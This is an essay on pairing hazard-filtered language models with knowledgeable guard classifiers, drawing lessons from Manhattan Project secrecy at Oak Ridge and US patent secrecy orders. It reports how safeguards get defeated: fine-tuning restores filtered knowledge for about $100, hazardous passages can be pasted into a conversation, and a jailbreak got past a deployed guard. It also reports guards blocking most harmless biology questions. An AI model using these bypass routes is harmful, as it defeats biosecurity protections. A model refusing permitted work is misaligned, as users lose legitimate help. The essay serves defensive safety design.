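# What need-to-know secrecy suggests about AI guard systems that hold hazard knowledge

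## Guards that hold hazard knowledge and models that lack it

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which is relevant to making biological or nuclear weapons or breaking into computers. A developer who doesn't want to give every user this knowledge can leave the text out of training so that the model never learns it. The developer can also let the model learn it and add a second system that checks users' questions and the model's answers and blocks dangerous exchanges. Some AI safety designs combine these approaches by leaving the hazardous text out of the general model's training and giving only the checking system the knowledge needed to recognize the danger.

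Since at least the Second World War, governments have split knowledge between people in a similar way, so that a small vetted group can recognize a weapons secret, a forbidden export or a spy while most of the workforce can't. Parts of that history are well documented, whereas developers have so far tried only parts of the AI version.

### How the design works

The generator is the general model that answers users. Before training it, the developer picks a danger, such as the engineering of viruses, and filters material on that subject out of the training text. Training on the remaining text produces a hazard-filtered generator, which can write code or explain how a vaccine works but has little knowledge of the chosen danger.

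The guard is a separate classifier or model that holds the hazard knowledge the generator lacks. It checks each request before it reaches the generator and each answer before it reaches the user, and it flags or blocks the dangerous ones. Developers often build the guard in layers to save compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on guards for commercial use, the first layer uses very little compute. It screens every exchange by checking the generator's internal activity and selects which ones go on to a stronger classifier.

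Training the guard to recognize danger requires people who are allowed to see hazardous material. A small team writes the training examples, attacks the guard to find weaknesses, and updates it when outsiders find weaknesses the team missed or when the guard blocks too many harmless users. In the full design, this team and its guard hold nearly all the hazard knowledge in the system, which makes them the obvious target for a thief.

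### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the public evidence that a generator can lack knowledge of one subject and still be competent at the rest. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

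Their filter begins with a keyword blocklist. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, producing a list of about 6,000, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary page. A document with fewer than two of these terms passes with no further check, and about 92 percent of the main training documents did. The rest go to a small classifier that judges what each document is about and returns the harmless ones to the training data. Passing a suspicious item from a quick first check to a more expert second one is called escalation, and it reduces the computing needed. The classifier used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

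O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter at two strengths. The stricter version had no classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42 percent of the main training documents. The milder version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 percent.

To test what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on these questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing randomly among the four options. So the researchers kept only questions that other models couldn't get right from the answer options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered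 models scored at about chance, and on tests of unrelated knowledge they did as well as the unfiltered model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful capabilities.

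The filter does throw away a lot of good text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the Deep Ignorance classifier's recall at 98 percent, meaning that it catches 98 percent of dangerous documents. They put its precision at 44 percent, so more than half of the documents it flags are false positives, harmless documents flagged as dangerous. This seems acceptable for a training filter, since no one complains when an abstract is left out of the training data, but a guard with the same precision would turn away more honest biologists than attackers.

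In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter out individual words and phrases, which wastes less text than earlier filters that dropped whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. They then either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank placeholder. With replacement, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

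Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, and 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, so we shouldn't expect the figure of 7,000 to carry over to nerve agents in a frontier model. The trend is probably more useful than the number. Filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as models grew, and other groups have since found the same in language models of up to 5 billion parameters and in protein models.

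A model has to recognize a question in order to refuse it, and Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to do this even for a subject filtered out of its training data, at least when the filtering removes tokens rather than whole documents. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. A token-filtered model seems to learn to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, but it can distinguish little within the unfamiliar subject. The filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) found that refusals become more selective the more knowledge of the hazardous subject a model retains. So a hazard-filtered generator can refuse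 a whole field, but it can't refuse only the dangerous questions within it. The main argument for a knowledgeable guard is that making this distinction requires knowledge of the field.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, or train it further, to put back what the developer left out. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The Deep Ignorance models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

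Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that undoing the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. In their own experiments, they removed virus proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, then trained the models on the removed sequences. Recovery cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest. The estimates assume that the attacker has the removed data and knows how to run the training. These requirements are the real barriers, and they are much harder to meet when the removed material is secret than when it is in published virology papers.

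*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) raises the cost of an attack by actively pushing a model away from a subject during training, in addition to filtering. In a test on a billion-parameter model, again with medicine as the stand-in, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as they needed when filtering was the only defense. Even if that factor carried over to the Deep Ignorance models, which is untested, the cost of the attack would rise only from $100 to $2,000.

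All of this concerns models whose weights anyone can download. A guard is no use there, because whoever runs the model can delete the guard. Pairing a guard with a generator that lacks hazard knowledge makes sense mainly for models that stay on the developer's servers, where users can't freely retrain anything. The generator's ignorance is then a backstop if the guard fails. In O'Brien's example, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

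Users of a hosted model can still paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped them from using the passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The researchers reply that someone who can find the passage could usually read it without the model's help. That is fair for a single abstract but less convincing for an attacker who has a hundred papers and no idea how they fit together. The guard therefore has to read what users supply as well as what they ask.

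O'Brien and colleagues also saw a use for this weakness. A provider could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful applications, in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data produces one model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. A hospital laboratory with good reasons to ask about viruses would need a second model, trained from scratch on a different selection of text. Knowledge localization avoids the second training run. The model trains on the hazardous text, but the training steers what it learns from that text into a small set of parameters that the developer can later switch off.

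Shilov and colleagues reserve a few of the model's components for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only those components change. They are off when it trains on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the model learns to do without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero. This method tolerates labelling mistakes, because unlabelled hazardous text still mostly changes the reserved components, which have already specialized in it. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker then needed 92 million tokens to restore the subject, as many as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after a standard method of erasing knowledge from a trained model. The method made general training about 6 percent slower.

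Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a large shared core, E₁, and a small module for each sensitive subject. For an input x, the output of the layer is

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on virology always trains the virology module and trains the shared core only part of the time. In a model of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, a single training run came close to matching five separately filtered models at a fifth of the training cost.

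The modular method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same grasp of the removed subjects. Filtered models scored 0.85, so they still knew a good deal about those subjects, while modular models scored 0.60.

A company could thus train once and serve a version with the virology module to vetted laboratories and a version without it to everyone else. Roland and colleagues connect this to least privilege, the computer security rule that a user should have only the permissions the task requires. The method might also help developers build the guard. The smaller classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is adapted from a general model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a general model with the hazard knowledge filtered out would be a poor place to start. A developer could leave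 the module on in the guard and off in the generator, though Roland and colleagues did not test that. They also acknowledge that their largest model had 5 billion parameters, that some subjects may overlap too much with useful ones to separate, and that the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant could strengthen or weaken the separation.

### What the leading systems do

Many leading systems of 2026 put a guard around a model that has extensive knowledge of the dangerous subject. Most large developers filter their training data to some extent, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the removal worked.

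Anthropic guards its most capable models with classifiers, which it described at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as "separate AI systems" that detect misuse and stop the main model from responding. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Claude Mythos 5, offered to a small group of vetted organizations, was the same model as Fable 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. The November versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organizations that pass a verification program in cybersecurity or the life sciences. The loss in performance for ordinary users can be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page reports scores of 75.3 percent for Mythos and 74.6 percent for Fable on a test of scientific research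 tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

Some customers may have the hazard knowledge and others may not, but the same parameters serve both, so anyone who gets past Fable's guard can reach all of it. Within weeks of the launch, a jailbreak, a technique for talking a model past its safeguards, led the US government to put export controls on the models, and Anthropic suspended access. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The guard was the only layer that Anthropic could change quickly, and that speed is an advantage of guards over filtering.

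The guard also flagged harmless questions. Anthropic had tuned it cautiously, so at launch it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

Much of this trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all items that are truly dangerous before anyone checks them. The share of flagged items that are truly dangerous is

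(recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Suppose also that the guard has a recall of 98 percent and flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the refusal rate on ordinary chats to which *Constitutional Classifiers++* tunes its systems. Out of a million requests the guard then catches about ten dangerous ones and flags about a thousand harmless ones, so only one flag in a hundred is real. Perfect recall would hardly change that. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double the share of real flags. The arithmetic is the same for an official who screens export licences or looks for spies among colleagues.

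Pairing a generator that lacks hazard knowledge with a guard that has it is partly a proposal. The generators that lack this knowledge are research models with a few billion parameters, while the guards in commercial use are paired with models that have it.

### Terms and questions from government secrecy

Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person or unit learns only its own part. A clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that the government may trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may see particular information only if their job requires it. US law has a separate category, Restricted Data, for secret information on designing nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for energy.

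AI companies have begun to rebuild some of these secrecy practices, whether or not they had the precedent in mind. Anthropic's verification programs resemble a clearance. Its plan in June to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards, but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on, is close to need-to-know. Compartmentalization between the generator and the guard within a system is still mostly missing.

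The human precedents range from the Manhattan Project to the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and the same questions apply to each. Who holds the knowledge, and how little can everyone else know and still work safely? What crosses the boundary between the two groups? It could be a list of warning signs, a yes or no without explanation, or a report with the secrets removed, and each reveals something about what was withheld. How does the institution find, vet and keep the few who know, and what protects it from insiders who misuse their authorized access? How did the arrangement fail? A vetted group can miss the danger, raise more false positives than it can handle, leak the secrets, or recognize the danger but never tell the people who could have acted.

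## The Manhattan Project and the criticality danger at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, set the pattern for much of the government secrecy that followed. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of it in September 1942. Its factories ultimately employed hundreds of thousands of people and cost close to $2 billion in 1945 money, according to Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer*. Groves wanted very few of these workers to know they were helping to make a bomb.

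### How Groves divided the work

Groves divided the project first by place. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, plants separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, from the common form. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Each worker wore a badge with a photograph, a job title and a level of clearance. Construction workers and junior engineers generally had red or blue badges and learned only what their own task required. Senior scientists had white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. At Los Alamos they could also attend lectures where the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed progress and unsolved problems.

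Plant workers were told very little. William Wilcox, a chemist who reached Oak Ridge in October 1943, worked with uranium but could refer to it only by the code name "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. In his memoir *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1976) recalled that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be, and that the people under them did not know what they were working on.

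The museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. That is probably a slight exaggeration, since the civilian science chiefs Vannevar Bush and James Conant also followed it from senior positions, but certainly very few people knew about all of it.

The civilian committee that took over uranium research in June 1940 already required compartmentalization and clearances for all employees, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center. Groves expanded the security system and centralized control of it. His security officers eventually worked from eleven branch offices across the country. When a War Department reorganization risked scattering counterintelligence among regional commands, he moved the unit that covered the atomic project into his own organization.

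The official reasons for secrecy mostly concerned the enemy. If Germany and Japan didn't know about the bomb, they were less likely to speed up their own work or sabotage the American plants, and the bomb's first use would come as a surprise. Groves also feared that an enemy spy network could reconstruct the project from stray phrases and place names. On that view even trivial details needed protecting, and his staff ran a large campaign against "loose talk".

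### What secrecy cost in speed

Many scientists thought the secrecy rules would slow them down. Emilio Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, accepted the need for secrecy but argued that nobody could develop a new technology while strictly dividing the data, because useful information often came from subjects that seemed remote. For example, by July 1944 his own group's measurements on tiny samples at Los Alamos had shown that the planned way of setting off a plutonium bomb wouldn't work. This put about half of the whole project's work at risk, and the laboratory had to switch to a different design. It could do so quickly partly because the designers were allowed to know the results.

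Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who helped Albert Einstein write his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, became the best-known critic of compartmentalization. He argued that it delayed the work because people who each held part of an answer never got to combine the parts. Segrè thought Groves learned to appreciate almost every kind of scientist except Szilard. Szilard did support some secrecy, and in 1939, well before the Army was involved, he and other refugee physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission.

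Feynman's account gives a rough and unreliable measure of how much secrecy slowed the work. He took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations for the bomb on IBM punch-card machines. The Army had picked them for their engineering ability but told them nothing, so the numbers they processed meant nothing to them. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain what the work was for, and the soldiers began working nights and inventing better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. But Feynman had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anyone, and the group had started running two or three problems through the machines at once. The explanation surely helped, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from it.

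Groves put speed ahead of secrecy when he had to choose. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled, and he applied this to clearances too. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party and suggested giving him bodyguards who would also keep watch on him. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance within weeks, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". The National Counterintelligence Center recounts that Groves later acknowledged that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

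Groves was just as flexible about scientists from enemy countries. He had each physicist vouch for colleagues he knew well. Someone suggested that they swear on the Bible, but Groves thought most of them were unbelievers. He also had a low opinion of their sense of honor, so they swore on their scientific reputations instead. Segrè, who was technically an enemy alien, vouched for Enrico Fermi, and others vouched for Segrè, so the guarantees were circular.

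The historian Stanley Goldberg writes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components the project needed. If Groves was right, complaints from Los Alamos are a poor measure of how much secrecy harmed the project as a whole. Most of the workforce was building and running plants, and a person can pour concrete or watch a dial without knowing what the product is for. Secrecy most hindered people solving new problems, and Groves relented in their case, letting Oppenheimer hold weekly scientific meetings inside the Los Alamos fence. Szilard may still have been right that a more open project could have built the bomb sooner, but no such project was run for comparison.

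### How well the secret held

Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks of project information. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* takes this figure from the project's declassified official history, which also records about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached that tiny quantities of uranium-235 held devastating energy, but that God's power was greater. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and concluded that it was harmless.

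These counts include only what the officers found, so they don't measure recall. A high count could mean that the project had many leaks or that the staff was diligent.

The mail censors at Los Alamos had to find secrets in ordinary letters, and by Feynman's account they often judged a letter by its form. They removed a shopping list from one of his wife's letters because they took it for a code, and they sent back a letter of his that contained the decimal digits of 1 divided by 243. Yet they passed a letter that gave the location and size of a hole in the security fence, because he wrote it as a complaint about the administration, which the rules allowed. Feynman enjoyed making the censors look foolish and may have polished these stories, but we'd expect a guard that knows the rules better than the subject to make both errors, stopping harmless letters and passing revealing ones.

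To keep atomic energy out of the news, the government had to tell editors not to mention it. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary code for the wartime press, sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium and other topics. The list also named elements such as hafnium and rhenium that had little to do with the bomb. These made the request less revealing, but any editor who read it could still work out that the government cared a great deal about atomic energy. Missing publications could also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

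The most damaging leak came from a fully trusted insider. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the scientists Britain sent to help. The Americans relied on British vetting of him. He worked in the theoretical division, where he had good reason to know how the bomb worked, and he passed what he knew to the Soviet Union. Feynman was his friend and once borrowed the car that Fuchs used to take secrets to Santa Fe. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him.

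Fuchs's spying supports Groves's side of the dispute. The open discussion that helped Los Alamos solve problems also gave Fuchs, who worked in the theoretical division, more to pass on. Strict compartmentalization would have limited what he could take, but the bomb might have taken longer to build, and he would still have had the information he needed for his own work.

The people who decide what to release can also be a weak point. After the war, the physicist Frederic de Hoffmann decided which Los Alamos documents the government could declassify. The originals were in a library vault with armed guards. De Hoffmann got tired of going back and forth, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman found the office door open one Saturday and guessed the combination, the first digits of the mathematical constant e, which opened all nine cabinets.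 A guard that holds hazard knowledge, like a reviewer, needs the secrets close at hand to do its job, so it needs the same security as the vault.

### Uranium in water

The danger at Oak Ridge arose from ignorance inside the project. A chain reaction begins when there is enough uranium-235 close together for the neutrons from each splitting atom to split at least one more. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a chain reaction can start with much less uranium in a water solution than in dry metal. Engineers call an accidental chain reaction a criticality accident, and its burst of radiation can kill people nearby.

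As Feynman tells it, Oak Ridge was getting its first tiny amounts of separated uranium-235 and practicing the chemistry for a large plant when a measurement problem brought the danger to light. The staff could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even though Los Alamos kept sending instructions. Segrè said he would have to go and see for himself. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

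Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it, and they said yes. "Won't it explode?" he asked. Nobody there had heard that it could. The Army responded that it should never have let any information through, because now the staff were upset.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much material a bomb needed and had calculated that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium at one time. The calculation was sensible for dry metal, but whoever made it didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a smaller amount of uranium sustain a chain reaction.

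Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where the uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be brought together. Robert Christy's group handled the calculations for solutions, and Feynman's handled those for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results, but he got pneumonia, so Feynman went instead.

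Feynman toured the plant and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls. That night Feynman explained where the dangers were. The remedies were fairly simple, such as spacing the boxes apart and adding a neutron absorber to the solutions.

The next day Feynman had a big meeting with the company's managers, its technical staff and several generals. Beforehand, the lieutenant escorting him passed on a colonel's order to tell the staff what to do to be safe, but not how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people couldn't obey a set of rules unless they understood how it worked. He used the sentence Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless the staff were fully informed.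 The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

So Feynman explained the physics, which was elementary at Los Alamos but entirely new to his audience. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plants.

A few months later they asked Feynman back to check the design of the new plant. Two engineers rushed him through a stack of blueprints. They had designed the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman couldn't read the drawings and was too embarrassed to say so. He pointed at a symbol that might have been a valve or a window, and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the lines up and down, then told him he was right and they had missed one. Finding the fault took his knowledge of neutrons, their knowledge of the piping, and a good deal of luck.

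### How far to trust the story

Nearly all of this comes from one memoir, which Feynman published about thirty years after the events. He was a famous storyteller, and in his stories he usually outwits an official. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* also says that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, which supports the claim that he visited but not the story of the five minutes at the window.

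A short history by the physicist Hugh Paxton, reprinted in the Los Alamos training manual *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), also says that the wartime plants "had to proceed without criticality safety guidance". But Paxton gives a different reason from Feynman's. The experiments that would have supplied the guidance needed enriched uranium and plutonium, and there was hardly any yet. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the ignorance at Oak Ridge, since some of the missing knowledge did not exist yet. Feynman may also have exaggerated how alone he was, since physicists at Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories gave another plant there early advice on criticality.

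But the principle was not secret. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that Fermi's group had found in the 1930s that hydrogen slows neutrons and that slow neutrons work best, and that by March 1940 American physicists had shown that uranium-235 is the isotope they split. Scientists only began withholding papers on fission around then. A chemist at Oak Ridge could in theory have found the danger in a library, but he would have needed to know that he was concentrating uranium-235 and to have some reason to look. Compartmentalization made both less likely. I think this is the most useful detail in the episode, because it means that secrecy could hide a danger even when the physics was public.

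The danger was real too. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists an accident at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant in June 1958, when wash water entered a uranium nitrate solution, the same kind of liquid that alarmed Segrè. The workers were in more danger than the building, and the listing records no physical damage and a cost of $1,000, so Feynman's claim that the wartime plant "would have blown up" is probably too strong.

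### Do rules fail without reasons?

People often follow safety rules they don't understand, so Feynman's claim that they can't is too strong if taken literally. The later safety literature supports a weaker version. In a 1972 report that Schlesser reprints, Paxton warned against controlling the details of safety from a distance. He thought this makes the people on the spot less alert because they assume someone else is looking after them.

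In the same manual, safety specialist Roy Reider gives evidence on the other side. He describes a series of explosions that killed six employees at his laboratory, and the most common failing beforehand was a lack of proper operating procedures. Understanding the danger doesn't keep people safe by itself either. Louis Slotin, who advised on criticality experiments for Oak Ridge, understood it as well as almost anyone, but he died in 1946 after a piece of equipment slipped during an experiment he was doing by hand. After that, the laboratory ran such experiments by remote control.

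So rules and physical safeguards provide much of the protection. Understanding matters most in situations the rules don't cover, as with the boxes behind the wall. Someone at Los Alamos could have written a rule limiting the number of boxes in a room, and the staff could have obeyed it perfectly while stacking more boxes next door.

### Refusals in a model that keeps the knowledge

A similar problem arises with language models that refuse dangerous questions, and a July 2026 experiment offers some evidence on whether hazardous knowledge helps them do so. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse hazardous biology questions but still answer harmless ones in neighboring fields. Their method, Token Inoculation, leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and ties its use to a special marker.

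They began with ordinary chat models and trained them further on biology papers, placing the marker before the roughly 40 percent of sentences that scored as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the marker came before the answer and, for 500 of the same questions, to refuse when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, so users get the refusals.

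Token Inoculation cut the main 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hazardous test from 79.2 to 17.9 percent, while its average score on tests of biology and general knowledge fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. Refusal training without the hazardous answers cut the hazardous score further, to 1.9 percent, but the average score dropped to 47.9. With this training, the model also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 under Token Inoculation.

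To test whether knowledge was responsible, the researchers varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, from 30 to 100 percent. They measured

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused),

which is 0 if the model refuses both kinds equally often and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous kind. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge were more selective. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. This is a real trend with plenty of scatter.

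The less knowledgeable models had learned wrong answers, whereas the Oak Ridge staff and hazard-filtered generators like the Deep Ignorance models lack the answers altogether. This result therefore doesn't confirm Feynman's argument for AI, since a misinformed model might draw the line worse than an ignorant one. Lee and colleagues also tested neither a model with filtered training data nor a separate guard, so their result is only indirect evidence about the full design.

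The refusals were also imprecise. When the model had to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list, it refused 88 percent of the hazardous questions but also 30 percent of the virology ones. The hazard score is rough too, because it depends on how closely a sentence resembles lists of keywords.

For Groves, the larger problem would be that the model still has the hazardous knowledge. With the marker in place, it answers 80 percent of the hazardous questions correctly, about as many as before. Typing the marker into a question doesn't unlock these answers and makes refusals slightly more common. But an insider who controls the company's servers could supply the marker properly, and the researchers don't claim to protect against someone who has a copy of the model.

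### What a separate guard could make up for

A guard with the hazard knowledge could sort dangerous virology questions from harmless ones, which a generator without that knowledge does badly. The generator's ignorance is also more useful than the ignorance at Oak Ridge was. The plant workers had to handle uranium whether they understood it or not, so keeping them uninformed protected the secret but endangered them. A generator that lacks the hazard knowledge can't reveal it even if someone tricks the guard. Feynman's objection therefore seems to me much weaker for deliberate misuse.

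The Oak Ridge comparison still applies to accidents. Suppose a biologist asks a hazard-filtered generator to plan an experiment, and one step would make a virus more dangerous without the biologist realizing it. The generator can't warn the biologist because it lacks the hazard knowledge. The guard can block the plan, but if it returns only "blocked", the biologist gets a rule without a reason, as the colonel wanted for the Oak Ridge staff. Explaining the reason would reveal some of the hazard knowledge. That risk is probably worth taking for well-meaning users with a clearance, but often not for anonymous users.

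Segrè was an expert and walked through the plant himself, yet he overlooked the boxes in the next room. A guard that checks one exchange at a time could similarly miss a dangerous project spread over many harmless-looking requests, so it needs to review whole conversations and long tasks. It also can't rely on the generator to request help. Nobody at Oak Ridge asked Los Alamos about chain reactions, and Segrè visited Oak Ridge only because the measurements kept coming out wrong.

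## How the US Patent Office screens inventions with a secret list

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has staff who screen patent applications for inventions that could harm national security if they became public. They refer suspicious applications to experts in the defense agencies. Nobody at Oak Ridge had the similar job of noticing when a chemist's work needed a physicist's opinion.

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, and the government publishes the description. Publication is a problem when the invention is, for example, a new warhead component. Congress let the Patent Office keep inventions secret during the First World War and again from July 1940. According to Nestor's 2026 legal critique, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*,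 the wartime orders would have lapsed once the United States was formally at peace with Japan. Congress kept the system going with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

### How an application becomes secret

The Patent Office's Licensing and Review group screens applications for security risks. Its main guide is the Patent Security Category Review List, which describes subjects where publishing technical details might damage national security. USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) says the screeners also consult export control lists.

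The defense agencies supply the review list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Patent Security Review Process* (2010) defines it as the technologies that parts of the department have asked to review. A match therefore means that some part of the department wants to look at the application, not that anyone has found the invention dangerous, so the screeners can do their job without knowing what makes a particular design dangerous.

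The Patent Office sends matching applications to the agencies. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) runs this stage for the military. According to its *Patent Security Reviews* page, DTSA distributes the applications through a web-based case system, collects the answers and returns them to the Patent Office. The Department of Energy has a separate right to see every application that concerns atomic energy. According to USPTO's *120 Secrecy Orders* (2022), the office won't publish an application under review until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later.

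If one agency asks for a secrecy order, the Commissioner for Patents must issue it. The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention in any form, including in a talk or a sales pitch. Violating it can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it every year without limit.

An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order. The office forwards the petition to the defense agency, which decides whether its own order was justified. After a refusal, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The inventor can also informally ask the agency which passages are sensitive. The agency may agree to drop the order if the inventor removes those passages and the rest still explains how to make the invention work.

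The Patent Office closely protects what it has already identified as secret. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes a locked vault that only screened, cleared and trained staff can enter, and the office still refuses electronic petitions about secrecy orders. But most applications arrive through its ordinary electronic filing system, and until someone recognizes that an invention is dangerous, its application gets only the same confidentiality as any other pending application.

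### Two legal tests and three types of order

The law sets a lower threshold for secrecy when the government has a property interest in an invention. An agency can have such an invention made secret if disclosure "might be" detrimental to national security. For a purely private invention, "might be" is enough only to show the application to the agencies, and they must conclude that disclosure "would be" detrimental before they can ask for a secrecy order.

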